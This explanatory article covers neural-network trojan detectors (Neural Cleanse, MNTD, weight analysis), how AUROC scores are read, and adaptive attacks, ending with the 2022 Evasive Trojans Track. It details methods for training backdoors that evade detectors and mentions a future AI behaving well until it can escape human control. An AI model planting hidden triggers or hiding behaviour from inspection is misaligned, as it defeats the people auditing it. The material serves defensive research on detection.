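# Evasive trojans and whether trojan detection scores hold up against adaptive attackers

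## Trojans, detectors and what a detection score measures

A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network works as its user expects. Companies and government agencies often use models that somebody else trained, and they seldom see the training data, so a buyer who suspects a trojan usually has only the finished model to examine. A trojan detector takes a whole model, without any triggered inputs, and returns a score for how likely the model is to contain a trojan.

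Much of the evidence about detectors comes from competitions. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI, whose test team trained thousands of clean and trojaned networks and ranked detectors on a public leaderboard. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the programme's final account. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest at the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference that also invited entrants to build trojans that escape detection. A high place on a detection leaderboard shows that a detector finds the trojans the organisers chose to insert. The same detector may do much worse on a trojan made by somebody who has studied it.

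### A trojan in a traffic-sign classifier

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Its network finds road signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The trigger was a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign. The target label, the answer the attacker wants, was "speed limit". Gu et al. added copies of training photographs of stop signs with the square pasted on and the label changed to "speed limit". The network learned to label stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs, along with the real task.

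The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, was 90.3%, so the network classified about nine in ten stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on clean photographs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the trojan. A user who tests the model only on ordinary photographs would see nothing alarming in that accuracy. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell more, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a buyer has no trojan-free version of the model to compare it with. The trojan also worked outside the dataset. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

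Other trojans can use a faint texture blended over the whole image as the trigger. In an "all-to-all" attack, the trigger makes the model give each class a different wrong label, for instance labeling every handwritten digit as the next one up, so there is no single target label.

The concept of a trojan is also less sharply defined than the stop-sign case suggests. A network that keeps getting one class wrong may contain a trojan or may just be badly trained. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an honestly trained network, can produce much the same symptoms, so detectors look for symptoms that honest networks also show to some degree. Reese and colleagues report that the test team tried to separate trojans from these other causes by training accurate models that resisted adversarial examples, but that false positives remained a major issue.

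### How detectors look for trojans

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a trojan's trigger from the network's behaviour. The best-known version, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues), takes each output label in turn and searches for the smallest patch that sends images of every other class to that label. The search minimises the classification error with respect to the candidate label plus λ·|m|, where |m| is the size of the patch and λ is the weight given to size. A label that needs a far smaller patch than the others is suspect, because a trojan lets a small pattern redirect inputs to its target label. On a handwritten-digit network with a 16-pixel trigger, the search returned a patch of size 12 in the same place. A related detector, *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), raises the activation of one neuron at a time and checks whether the score for one output label rises regardless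 of the input.

A meta-classifier is a detector trained on many clean and trojaned models, much as an image classifier is trained on pictures. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the main example, MNTD, which judges a model by its outputs on a few tuned queries. A meta-classifier's ability to recognize trojans comes from the examples in its training set.

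Weight analysis examines a model's parameters without running the model. Typical features are the norms of the weight matrices (measures of their overall size), extreme values and statistical moments. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) reports that trojaned networks do not have larger norms, as one might expect given that they must react strongly to a small trigger. This result is a reason for some caution, because a feature may separate clean from trojaned models in one collection without anyone knowing why, which leaves little reason to trust it on the next. Weight analysis is fast, and Reese and colleagues found that it works best on smaller models for which the detector's owner has a reference set. It also overlaps with meta-classification, because many weight-analysis detectors learn from labelled models.

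### Computing an AUROC

Competitions usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of trojaned models caught against the share of clean models wrongly flagged at each alarm threshold. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores above a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. A detector that does no better than chance gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

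Suppose a detector gives three clean models the scores 0.10, 0.35 and 0.60, and three trojaned models the scores 0.30, 0.70 and 0.90. Matching each clean model with each trojaned model gives nine pairs.

| | Clean, 0.10 | Clean, 0.35 | Clean, 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned, 0.30 | higher | lower | lower |
| Trojaned, 0.70 | higher | higher | higher |
| Trojaned, 0.90 | higher | higher | higher |

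The trojaned model scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 77.8%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the 0.90 to 0.65 would not affect it.

Putting a minus sign in front of every score reverses the order of each pair, so the AUROC becomes 2/9, or 22.2%. In general, when there are no ties, reversing the scores turns an AUROC of s into 100% − s. A detector at 30% therefore carries as much information as one at 70%, while a detector at 50% carries none. Mazeika and colleagues ran into this in 2022, when their metric turned out to reward entrants for pushing two of the baseline detectors below 50%, although reversing those detectors' scores would have exposed the same trojans.

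The reversal helps only an owner who knows it is needed. If a detector scores 95% on common trojans and 30% on one unusual kind, reversing it gives 5% on the common ones and 70% on the unusual kind. An owner who does not know which kind to expect has no good way to use the information in the 30% score.

AUROC also doesn't show where to put the threshold or how rare trojans are, and a person screening models needs to know both. In the example above, an alarm threshold of 0.50 catches two of the three trojaned models and flags one of the three clean ones. Half the networks in the 2022 detection track contained a trojan, according to *Tracks*, the contest's description of its tasks, but Xu and colleagues point out that most models in practice are benign. If only one of 1,000 models is trojaned, a detector that catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones will raise about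 100 false alarms and at most one true one. Its AUROC would be the same if half the models were trojaned. The contest's secondary metrics included a more practical figure, the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the trojaned networks.

### Three quantities behind the word "score"

An AUROC depends on both the detector and the population of models it is tested on. Xu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on handwritten-digit networks carrying five kinds of trojan. It scored 92.4% on small patches, 89.9% on blended triggers and 95.0% on "latent" trojans, which stay inactive until the user adapts the model to a new task. It scored only 51.5% on all-to-all trojans, and no better than 50% on an attack that is applied to an already trained network without its training data. Neural Cleanse fails on all-to-all trojans because it searches for one label that is unusually easy to reach,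 and these trojans create no such label. MNTD scored above 99% on all five kinds. None of the trojans were designed to evade either detector, yet Neural Cleanse's scores still ranged from 95.0% down to chance.

Here, s(D, A) is the AUROC of detector D at distinguishing models trojaned by attack A from a fixed set of clean models. A detector's "score" may mean any of three things.

The **leaderboard score** is the average of s(D, A) over the attack distribution, the population of trojaned models that the organisers generated. If a share p(A) of those models comes from attack A, it equals

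Σ p(A) · s(D, A).

This is exact because AUROC is a probability over pairs and a random trojaned model comes from attack A with probability p(A). The organisers choose the weights p(A), which need not reflect what an attacker would do.

The **fixed-detector floor** is the lowest s(D, A) that an attacker can reach while D stays as it is:

min over A of s(D, A), with attack success rate at least τ.

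The trojan must reach a minimum attack success rate τ, because otherwise an attacker could escape every detector by planting no trojan at all. The 2022 contest set τ at 97%. In this setting, the attacker acts after the detector is fixed.

The **retrained floor** lets the detector's owner respond. For each attack A the owner trains a fresh detector on samples of that very attack, while keeping to one family of detectors, such as meta-classifiers that read a model's outputs. Call the result D_A. The floor is then

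min over A of s(D_A, A), with the same condition on success.

A low value here means that this family of detectors cannot learn to recognise some trojans, even when given examples of them. Another family might be able to.

The fixed-detector floor cannot exceed the leaderboard score if the organisers' attacks all meet the success condition, because a minimum cannot exceed an average. It also cannot exceed the retrained floor if retraining finds the best member of the family for each attack, because that member does at least as well as any fixed one. Either the leaderboard score or the retrained floor can be the higher of the two.

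The leaderboard score, the fixed-detector floor and the retrained floor also differ in how well anyone can measure them. Organisers can measure a leaderboard score as precisely as they like by training more models. Nobody can try every attack, so the lowest score found so far is only an upper bound on the fixed-detector floor. An estimate of the retrained floor can be too high or too low, because a better attack might lower the score and a larger set of samples might let the same detector family score higher.

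An example with invented numbers shows how far the three can disagree. Suppose only four attacks exist and the organisers use the first three in equal shares. X, Y and Z are detectors from three different families.

| Invented AUROC, % | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 99 | 90 | 80 |
| Large patch | 97 | 88 | 78 |
| Blended trigger | 95 | 86 | 76 |
| Evasive trojan | 40 | 65 | 72 |
| Leaderboard score (mean of the first three) | 97 | 88 | 78 |
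| Fixed-detector floor (lowest of the four) | 40 | 65 | 72 |
| Evasive trojan, after retraining on it | 94 | 66 | 75 |

X wins the leaderboard by nine points but has the lowest worst-case score of the three detectors, at 40%. Inverting its output would raise that score to 60%, which is still the lowest. Adding the evasive trojan to the contest would not correct the ranking. With equal weight on all four attacks, X averages 82.75%, Y 82.25% and Z 76.5%, so X still comes first because its high scores on the other attacks offset its failure on this one.

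Retraining changes the order again. If it doesn't lower any score on the other three attacks, the floors after retraining are 94% for X's family, 66% for Y's and 75% for Z's. X may have learned a sharp signature of the organisers' trojans that the evasive trojan lacks, while the evasive trojan leaves some other trace that a newly trained X can detect. Y's family may rely on features that the evasive trojan barely changes, so more examples hardly help. Z ranks last on the leaderboard, but it would be the best choice for a buyer who expects unknown attackers and has no samples of their work.

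### Two meanings of "white-box"

Security researchers call a setting "white-box" when one party can see inside the other's system. In trojan detection, they use the term for two nearly opposite situations.

Xu and colleagues use the term for an attacker who knows the detector fully, including the meta-classifier's parameters and the exact queries it sends, and who trains a trojan against them. Because the detector stays fixed while the attacker adapts, such a test estimates the fixed-detector floor. "Adaptive attacker" is a clearer name, and it also covers someone who knows only the type of detector in use.

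*Tracks*, by contrast, uses "a white-box setting" to describe the contest's track for evasive trojans, where the organisers' server trained MNTD on the networks an entrant had submitted. Here the detector's owner sees samples of the attack and retrains the detector on them, so the test bears on the retrained floor. Entrants knew which detectors they would face and could adapt to the type, but they could not tune a trojan to the finished detector, because the server trained it after they submitted their networks.

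The same phrase describes an advantage for the attacker in one case and for the defender in the other. A trojan that "evades a white-box detector" in Xu's sense has evaded a detector with one particular set of parameters, and the detector's owner might make it useful again by retraining it. In the contest's sense, the trojan has evaded a detector already trained on samples of its kind, which is much harder. Few real defenders have such samples, since an attacker does not normally supply a few hundred labelled copies of the trojan in advance.

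Xu and colleagues also call a defender's access "white-box" when the defender can read a model's parameters as well as query it, while Reese and colleagues use the term for an attacker who can alter the training data. A claim about white-box evasion is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker and the defender could each see, and which of them moved last.

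## Detectors and the first adaptive attacks, 2019 to 2021

The papers that introduced the main trojan detectors reported very good results. Xu and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 97% for MNTD. Wang and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse flagged all six of their trojaned networks and none of the matching clean ones. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) reported tests on more than 700 models, with 100% detection on the datasets commonly used in trojan research. Its method, a form of weight analysis, checks whether one class stands out from the others in the network's final layer.

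These figures reflect what researchers believed before 2022. They come from tests on trojans whose makers had not tried to evade the detector. A few groups, including Xu's, also tested attackers who knew which detector they faced, and the detectors did much worse against them.

### Neural Cleanse: a smallest trigger for each label, then an outlier test

For each output label, Neural Cleanse searches for a mask m and a pattern Δ. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and the altered image is

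x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

The pattern Δ replaces the original pixels where the mask m is 1 and leaves them unchanged where it is 0. The search adjusts m and Δ until more than 99% of clean images receive the candidate label with the patch applied. The size of the patch is the sum of the mask values.

The outlier test then compares the sizes across labels. Suppose a network has seven labels and the search returns patches of size 12, 80, 90, 100, 105, 110 and 120. The median is 100, and the distances from it are 88, 20, 10, 0, 5, 10 and 20. The median of those distances is 10. Neural Cleanse multiplies this by 1.4826 to get 14.8, then divides each label's distance by the result to get an "anomaly index". The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations when the data follow a bell curve. The label with the patch of 12 gets an index of 5.9, well over the alarm threshold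 of 2, and the label with the patch of 80 gets 1.3. If the trojan had needed a patch of 75 instead of 12, its index would have been only 1.7, and the network would have passed the test.

The test can't work on a network with two labels. The median lies halfway between the two patch sizes, so both sizes are equally far from it, and each label gets an index of 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, however small one of the patches is.

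In the main experiment of Wang and colleagues, all six trojaned networks had an index above 3 and all the clean ones were below 2. The gap was clear, though six pairs of networks are too few to estimate an AUROC precisely. The method was less precise at identifying which label the attacker had chosen. On a face-recognition network with 1,283 labels, it flagged that label and 23 others. It was also slow, taking about 15 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours for that network, though dropping unpromising labels early cut this to 1.3 hours.

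Wang and colleagues also tested trojans that break their detector's assumptions. A larger trigger requires a larger patch, and on traffic signs the index fell below the threshold once the trigger covered more than about a fifth of the image. Planting many trojans in one network also defeated the outlier test. Once more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign labels had their own trigger, small patches were no longer unusual, although the search still recovered the correct trigger for every infected label. Detecting a trigger that works only on images of one class requires a separate search for each pair of source and target labels, which multiplies the computation by the number of labels. Wang and colleagues tried this on one handwritten-digit network and found the trojan.

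These variants were hard cases, but the attacker never used the detector while training the network. Even on ordinary trojans, the results depended heavily on the task. When Xu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on speech-command networks, the detector scored 91.2% on short inserted sounds and 96.7% on blended ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, it scored 53.7% on patches and 57.2% on blended triggers, both close to chance. So even in 2019, the belief that detectors exceeded 90% relied on a selective reading of the results.

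### MNTD: learning from thousands of example models

A defender using MNTD first trains "shadow models", which perform the same task as the model under inspection but are trained on a much smaller set of clean data. Xu and colleagues used 2% of the original training set to train 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned shadow models. The shadow models were poor classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the clean ones were 39% accurate, compared with 61% for the models under inspection. Their low accuracy didn't matter much, because they are used only to teach the meta-classifier how a trojan changes a network's outputs.

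The owner doesn't know what trojan to expect, so the trojaned shadow models need to be varied. Xu and colleagues called their way of sampling them "jumbo learning". For each model they drew a trigger at random from the family

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x),

where m marks the pixels that the trigger touches, t is its pattern and α is its transparency. On images, the trigger was either a square two to five pixels wide or a faint pattern over the whole picture. They also drew the target label at random, and the share of training data to alter, between 5% and 50%.

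The next step is to choose the queries, and Xu and colleagues used ten. A model with ten classes returns ten numbers for each query, so its stacked outputs form a list of 100 numbers. The meta-classifier, a small two-layer network, turns this list into a score.

Random queries would often be uninformative, because a trojaned network behaves like a clean one on most inputs. MNTD therefore starts with random noise and tunes the queries together with the meta-classifier's parameters, making the outputs of clean and trojaned shadow models easier to tell apart. The whole calculation, from query through shadow model to final score, is differentiable, so gradients can be used to compute how a small change to a query would alter the error. Without tuning, the AUROC fell by as much as 30%.

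To inspect a new model, the owner feeds it the ten tuned queries and reads off the score. On handwritten digits this took under three milliseconds, against 57 seconds for Neural Cleanse, though the preparation took about 14 hours. The owner needs the suspect model's outputs but usually not its parameters. (Text models are an exception, since the tuned queries have to enter the network after the layer that turns words into numbers.)

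MNTD scored between 89.2% and 99.99% on nine combinations of task and attack. It also detected triggers that jumbo learning never produced, such as an apple, a heart or a watermark, scoring from 96.7% to 99.9% on digits and from 89.4% to 97.6% on CIFAR-10. It did less well on unfamiliar network designs. When Xu and colleagues trained it on five designs and tested it on a sixth in a cats-versus-dogs task, the AUROC ranged from 81% to 90%, with only 32 test models per design.

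Despite results like these, there were signs that MNTD depended on its training examples and might not detect trojans in general. A version trained only on clean models scored from no better than 50% to 99.98%, depending on the task. The full version's tuned queries showed small local patterns, and Xu and colleagues suspected this was because most of the trojans in its training set had small local triggers. In addition, the unfamiliar trojans in these tests all came from attackers who had no reason to make a trojaned model's outputs resemble a clean one's.

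### An attacker with a copy of MNTD

Xu and colleagues then considered an attacker who has that reason and also a complete copy of MNTD. This attacker adds the detector's output to the training objective, so that the network learns its ordinary task and the trojan while also learning to be classified as clean. The attack relies on MNTD being differentiable, the same property that lets the owner tune the queries.

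Xu and colleagues report that a model trojaned with this attack "can always evade" plain MNTD, with a negligible loss of accuracy and attack success. They give no AUROC, so it is unclear how far it fell. A trojaned model evades detection once its score drops below the alarm threshold, even if it still scores higher than clean models.

In the proposed remedy, MNTD-robust, the owner draws the meta-classifier's parameters at random and never trains them. The owner tunes only the queries, using the same shadow models as before, until the meta-classifier separates clean models from trojaned ones. The attacker knows this procedure but not the parameters the owner drew. In the test, the attacker drew a separate random meta-classifier, tuned queries for it and trained a trojan to evade it. Xu and colleagues then measured how well the owner's detector detected the resulting trojaned model.

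| AUROC, % | Plain MNTD, ordinary trojans | MNTD-robust, ordinary trojans | MNTD-robust, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, patch | 99.77 | 99.37 | 88.54 |
| Digits, blended | 99.99 | 99.54 | 81.86 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 91.95 | 96.97 | 94.83 |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 95.45 | 84.39 | 75.60 |
| Speech, short insert | 99.90 | 96.61 | 88.86 |
| Speech, blended | 99.83 | 91.88 | 90.45 |
| Electricity use, short insert | 98.10 | 99.92 | 97.27 |
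| Electricity use, blended | 99.98 | 99.97 | 88.79 |
| Film reviews, inserted words | 89.23 | 96.81 | 94.78 |

On average, MNTD-robust scored 96.2% on ordinary trojans and 89.0% under attack. The score fell by 17.7 points on blended triggers in digits but by only 1.4 points on blended sounds in speech. On blended triggers in CIFAR-10, randomising the detector lowered the AUROC by 11 points compared with plain MNTD before any attacker adapted, and the attack lowered it by another 9.

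MNTD-robust did worse under attack in all nine of Xu and colleagues' cases. Their figures therefore don't support their remark that detection sometimes improved under attack, or their suggestion that evading one random meta-classifier can make a trojan easier for another to detect. The scores under attack are higher only than plain MNTD's scores on ordinary trojans, and only for CIFAR-10 patches and film reviews, where MNTD-robust already did better than plain MNTD without an attack.

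### Why a late random draw helps

The random draw helps because the owner makes it after the attacker has finished the trojan. A trojan trained against one meta-classifier has to look clean only on that meta-classifier's ten queries. A different draw leads to different queries, which may reveal traces that the attacker had no reason to remove.

Let R stand for the random draw and D_R for the detector it produces. An attacker who knows R can choose the best trojan for that particular detector. One who doesn't know R must choose a single trojan for all possible draws. If E denotes the average over draws, then

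E[min over A of s(D_R, A)] ≤ min over A of E[s(D_R, A)].

The left side is the average AUROC when the attacker knows each draw, and the right side is the lowest average AUROC that one trojan can achieve across all draws. The left side can't be larger, because an attacker who knows the draw could always use the same trojan every time. The gap between them is the benefit of randomness. It is large when different draws respond to different traces of a trojan, and it disappears when one trojan is best against every draw.

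This protection assumes that the attacker doesn't know the random numbers or the queries tuned to them. The attacker may know the detector's design, how the owner trains shadow models and the distribution the numbers are drawn from. Xu and colleagues suggest drawing new numbers for each detection task, which is practical because the shadow models, which take a lot of compute to train, can be reused. They also allow the same numbers to be used for a whole batch of models, as long as they stay secret. That could be risky if the attacker can submit many versions of a model and see each score, since the attacker would gradually learn what the detector responds to.

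The attacker in this test was also fairly limited, training against only a single draw of their own. An attacker could train against many draws at once to find a trojan that evades most of them, which is closer to the right side of the inequality. Xu and colleagues report no such attempt. Their 89.0% is therefore an upper limit on how well MNTD-robust would hold up against the best attack of this kind, and the true figure might be a good deal lower. A trojan would be hard to detect with any draw if it made the network's outputs resemble a clean network's on all inputs without the trigger. The evasive trojans in the 2022 contest used a similar approach, and they reduced MNTD's performance to chance.

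### Attacks on other defences

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, attacked other researchers' defences that examine a network's hidden layers, where triggered and clean images normally produce different patterns of activity. Two of these defences, spectral signatures and activation clustering, use the difference to remove poisoned images from the training data before the owner trains a new model. Tan and Shokri trained image classifiers so that the patterns became hard to tell apart.

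On CIFAR-10, filtering the training data by spectral signatures and then retraining cut the attack success rate to 1.5% for an ordinary trojan. For the adapted trojan, the rate was 97.3%, because nearly half of the poisoned images survived the filter. With activation clustering, the figures were 1.9% and 96.2%. A third defence, which removes the neurons that react most to the trigger, could still eliminate the adapted trojan, but only by reducing the network's accuracy to 20%, compared with 10% for guessing. None of these defences scores a whole model, so the results can't be compared directly with an AUROC for MNTD. They do show that an attacker may be able to use training to remove a statistical difference that appears reliably in ordinary trojans.

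Neural Cleanse had the same weakness. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov studied an attacker who tampers with a victim's training code. Their network sorted photographs into 1,000 classes and labelled any image with a nine-pixel trigger as "hen". To hide the trojan, they made the network resist the kind of patch that Neural Cleanse searches for but still respond to the real trigger.

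Neural Cleanse easily found the small trigger in a version of the network without this protection. In the protected version, the smallest patch it could find was larger than the one for a clean network. The trigger still worked on 99.9% of images, and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 0.9 points, to 68.2%. The experiment compared individual networks, so it shows that evasion is possible but doesn't measure a detection rate. This evasion is a more serious problem for Neural Cleanse than large triggers are, because the attacker's real trigger stayed tiny.

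Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made a wider comparison using *TROJANZOO*, a software platform for running many attacks against many defences under the same conditions. They complained that evaluations of defences often assumed attackers who did not adapt. In their tests on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse gave an average anomaly index above its threshold of 2 for six of eight attacks. It gave an index of 0.04 for an attack that adds a separate module to the network instead of retraining it, and 1.66 for one that optimises the trigger and the network together, which keeps the changes to the network small. The latter attack was not aimed at Neural Cleanse in particular.

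Pang and colleagues then adapted this joint-optimisation attack to four defences of different types, one at a time. Each adapted version did better than the original against the defence it targeted. Only one of the four defences, ABS, inspects whole models for trojans. Another, STRIP, screens individual inputs for triggers while the model is in use. Adapting the attack to STRIP reduced the share of triggered inputs that STRIP caught by more than 85 percentage points.

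In the same experiment, Pang and colleagues ran ABS on a network whose trojan they had adapted to evade STRIP, and ABS flagged all ten labels as infected. They explain that evading STRIP requires training the network to respond to strong copies of the trigger but not faint ones, and that this extra training leaves traces ABS can detect. They conclude that combining different defences may help against adaptive attackers. The evidence is thin because it comes from one attack and one pair of defences, and the attack was designed to evade only STRIP. An attacker who expected both defences could train the network to evade both.

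By the end of 2021, published attacks had beaten plain MNTD and Neural Cleanse, but researchers were slow to stop testing detectors against attackers who don't adapt. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) found that MNTD's AUROC on malware classifiers fell from 96.0% on a standard trojan to below 55.7% on a more selective one. *Game of Trojans* (Sahabandu, 2024) still described the leading output-based detectors as assuming a static attacker with no knowledge of them.

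No one in the early tests trained a new detector on samples of the evasive trojans, so the tests give almost no information about how well a retrained detector would catch them.

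## The Evasive Trojans Track of 2022

In the Evasive Trojans Track of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, entrants built trojans to escape detection. The organisers then trained a new copy of MNTD on each entrant's trojans and measured how well it could find them, an experiment that earlier work had left out. MNTD did no better than chance against the three best entries.

The contest as a whole was about how hard it is to find behaviour that somebody has deliberately hidden. Its website, Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), gives the practical reason that people download models from public libraries and attackers can upload to them. It also mentions a longer-term worry that a future AI system might behave well until it is powerful enough to escape human control. The organisers regarded trojans as the closest thing to this "treacherous turn" that researchers could study at the time.

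Mazeika and colleagues reported that 193 teams registered across the contest's five tracks and 70 of them made submissions. The evasive trojans track offered $5,000, $2,000 and $1,000 for the first three places, according to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Prizes*, and winners had to share their methods, code and models with the organisers.

### What the organisers' evasive trojans make alike

The organisers first made their own evasive trojans as a baseline for entrants to beat. Their companion paper, *How Hard Is Trojan Detection in DNNs?*, describes the method. It requires an attacker who controls the whole training process, such as someone who trains a model and uploads it to a public library. An attacker who can only slip altered images into somebody else's training data could not use it.

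Each trojaned network starts as a fully trained clean network and stays close to the clean population while it learns the trojan. A network trained from scratch with a trojan may differ from clean networks in many small ways, and a meta-classifier can learn to recognise any of them. Starting from a clean network avoids most of these differences.

The comparison has to be with a population because two clean networks with different random starting values already differ in nearly all their parameters. A detector's owner has no clean original to hold the suspect model against, and can only judge whether it looks like a typical clean network. The organisers therefore aimed at "distribution matching", making the whole collection of trojaned networks resemble the whole collection of clean ones, in both parameters and outputs. A reader's Chinese-language notes on the companion paper, *论文阅读笔记*, trace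 the idea to the Wasserstein distance between two populations P and Q:

W(P, Q) = min over pairings of the average distance between paired networks.

A pairing matches each trojaned network with one clean network. One possible pairing matches every trojaned network with the clean network it started from, so the average distance between a trojaned network and its starting point is at least W. Keeping each trojaned network near its starting point therefore keeps the two populations near each other.

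Two populations of networks can be close together and still easy to tell apart. Suppose some summary of the parameters equals 0 in every clean network and 0.001 in every trojaned one. A detector that reads this number would have an AUROC of 100%, even though the populations are very close. Real populations overlap, but a similar problem arises if learning a trojan moves many networks in the same direction. The notes report that with distribution matching alone, the trojaned networks' parameters shifted in a coordinated way, and a simple classifier easily found the trojans from summary statistics of the parameters.

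Randomisation is meant to remove this shared signature by giving each network's shift its own direction. If 200 networks shift by the same amount in unrelated directions, the shifts mostly cancel, and their average is only about 1/√200, or 7%, of what it would be if they all shifted in the same direction. A detector may still pick up that trojaned networks are more spread out than clean ones, but it can no longer look for one common change. Mazeika and colleagues left randomisation out of the contest baseline, so entrants competed against a weaker version of the full method.

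The method is also meant to make the trojan specific, so that only the exact trigger sets it off. Ordinary trojans often react to patterns that resemble their trigger, and a detector can exploit this without knowing the trigger. The contest's specificity detector, which *Tracks* describes, pastes random triggers onto ordinary images and averages the network's output probabilities. It then computes the entropy of that average, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the labels. Low entropy is suspicious because it means many different patterns lead to the same label.

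Suppose a clean digit classifier spreads its answers on these images evenly over the ten digits. Each digit has an average probability of 10%, and the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30, the maximum. If a trojan with target label 8 activates on half of the images, the average probability becomes 55% for 8 and 5% for each of the other digits, and the entropy falls to about 1.68. A trojan that ignores all the random triggers would leave the entropy at 2.30.

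Earlier researchers had tried to make trojans respond only to the right trigger by teaching the network to give the correct label whenever the trigger was wrong. According to the notes, the organisers thought a network that always did this would look unusual, because clean networks sometimes mislabel images with a strange patch. Their evasive trojans instead imitate how the clean starting network would respond to the wrong trigger, including its mistakes.

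Specificity probably also helps trojans evade MNTD. A tuned query can expose an ordinary trojan without matching its trigger exactly, because the trojan also reacts to similar patterns. To expose a fully specific trojan, the query would have to contain the trigger itself. The contest used a different random trigger for each network, and a five-by-five patch of black and white pixels already allows 2²⁵, or about 34 million, patterns, so a handful of queries has almost no chance of including the right one.

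Trojaned networks can't match clean ones exactly, because each must still respond to its trigger. The attacker therefore tries to confine the difference to inputs and features that the detector doesn't examine.

### The rules

Every entrant received 200 clean networks, which were small five-layer convolutional networks trained on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. Entrants also received 200 attack specifications, each with a trigger and a target label. For each specification, they had to train a network with that trojan, using any procedure, and upload its parameters to the organisers' server. Because the organisers chose the triggers, entrants could not win by picking ones that are easy to hide.

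The server first checked that the trojans worked. *Tracks* required an average attack success rate of at least 97% over the 200 networks, so an entrant with 188 perfect trojans could have included 12 that worked only half the time. The specifications set no minimum for accuracy on ordinary digits, but one of the detectors measured it.

The server then used three detectors to compare the 200 trojaned networks with 200 clean ones that the entrant had never seen. The accuracy detector measures only how well a network classifies clean images. Neither it nor the specificity detector needs training. MNTD scores a network by its outputs on tuned queries and must be trained, and the server took the training examples from the entrant's own submission.

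Testing MNTD on the same networks it was trained on would have inflated its score, so the organisers used five-fold cross-validation. If the folds are equal, the 400 networks are split into five groups, each with 40 trojaned and 40 clean networks. The server trains MNTD on four groups, measures its AUROC on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been the test set once. MNTD's score is the average of the five AUROCs. Each training run uses 160 trojaned and 160 clean networks, far fewer than the 2,048 of each that Xu and colleagues used, but the trojaned ones are samples of the same attack MNTD has to detect.

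An entrant's score was the highest of the three AUROCs, and the lowest score won. Using the highest makes sense because a defender can run all three detectors, so an attacker has to evade every one. But the accuracy and specificity detectors stay fixed while the attacker adapts, so their AUROCs are relevant to the fixed-detector floor, while MNTD's is relevant to the retrained floor. Readers can't tell from the published score which detector produced it.

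The Trojan Detection Challenge's *Evasive Trojans Track* (2022) opened on 19 July and allowed five submissions a day, or up to 450 before the test phase began on 17 October. The organisers also released code for running the evaluation locally. With that much feedback, entrants could end up with trojans that resembled only one particular set of clean networks. To prevent this, the organisers used a different set of 200 clean networks for the final ranking and allowed only five submissions in the test week. Mazeika also released new triggers and target labels for that phase in a post on the track's forum, *Test Phase Attack Specifications Are Available!* (mmazeika, 2022), so entrants had to train new networks.

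### The scores

| Trojans | Highest AUROC of the three detectors, % |
|---|---|
| Standard trojans (organisers) | 94.1 |
| Evasive baseline (organisers) | 73.9 |
| HRI, third place | 54.2 |
| NJUST, second place | 52.6 |
| Di Tang, first place | 49.3 |

The organisers' own method lowered the highest AUROC by about 20 points compared with standard trojans. The three winning teams lowered it by roughly another 20 to 25 points, to around chance level. All of these trojans still had to work on 97% of triggered images on average.

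MNTD's failure is the most important result. The table shows only the highest score among the three detectors, so MNTD scored at most 54.2% against any of the three teams. Mazeika and colleagues say that all the winning methods reduced it to chance, which surprised them because MNTD had learned from the submitted trojans and does well against standard ones. The early tests left open the possibility that a few examples of a new trojan would be enough to restore the detector's performance, but here 160 examples were not enough.

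Mazeika and colleagues believe this was the first time anyone had completely fooled MNTD "in a white-box manner". The claim holds only in the contest's sense of "white-box", since Xu and colleagues had already evaded a finished copy of plain MNTD in 2019.

The result is still an imprecise estimate of the retrained floor. MNTD might do better with several thousand samples instead of 160, which would mean the true floor for this family of detectors is higher. A more inventive attacker would not lower the floor much, because an AUROC of about 50% is already the worst a detector can do if its owner can reverse its output.

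### Pushing a detector below 50%

The contest's score did not account for that reversal, so it rewarded entrants for pushing the accuracy and specificity detectors below 50%.

Two imaginary teams show how the flaw could affect the ranking.

| Invented AUROC, % | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| MNTD | 51 | 50 |
| Accuracy detector | 50 | 30 |
| Specificity detector | 52 | 40 |
| Contest score (highest) | 52 | 50 |
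| Highest after reversing scores below 50% | 52 | 70 |

Team B wins under the contest's rules, although its trojans are much easier to find. A corrected score would replace each AUROC s with 50 + |s − 50| before taking the highest. The replacement value measures how far a detector is from chance in either direction.

Because of chance variation, a team can gain by pushing one detector to 30% even when MNTD stays at 50% and determines the score. If all three detectors are truly at 50%, each will come out a little above or below that on any particular set of networks, and the contest counts the highest result. If two of them are pushed far below 50%, only MNTD's variation affects the score.

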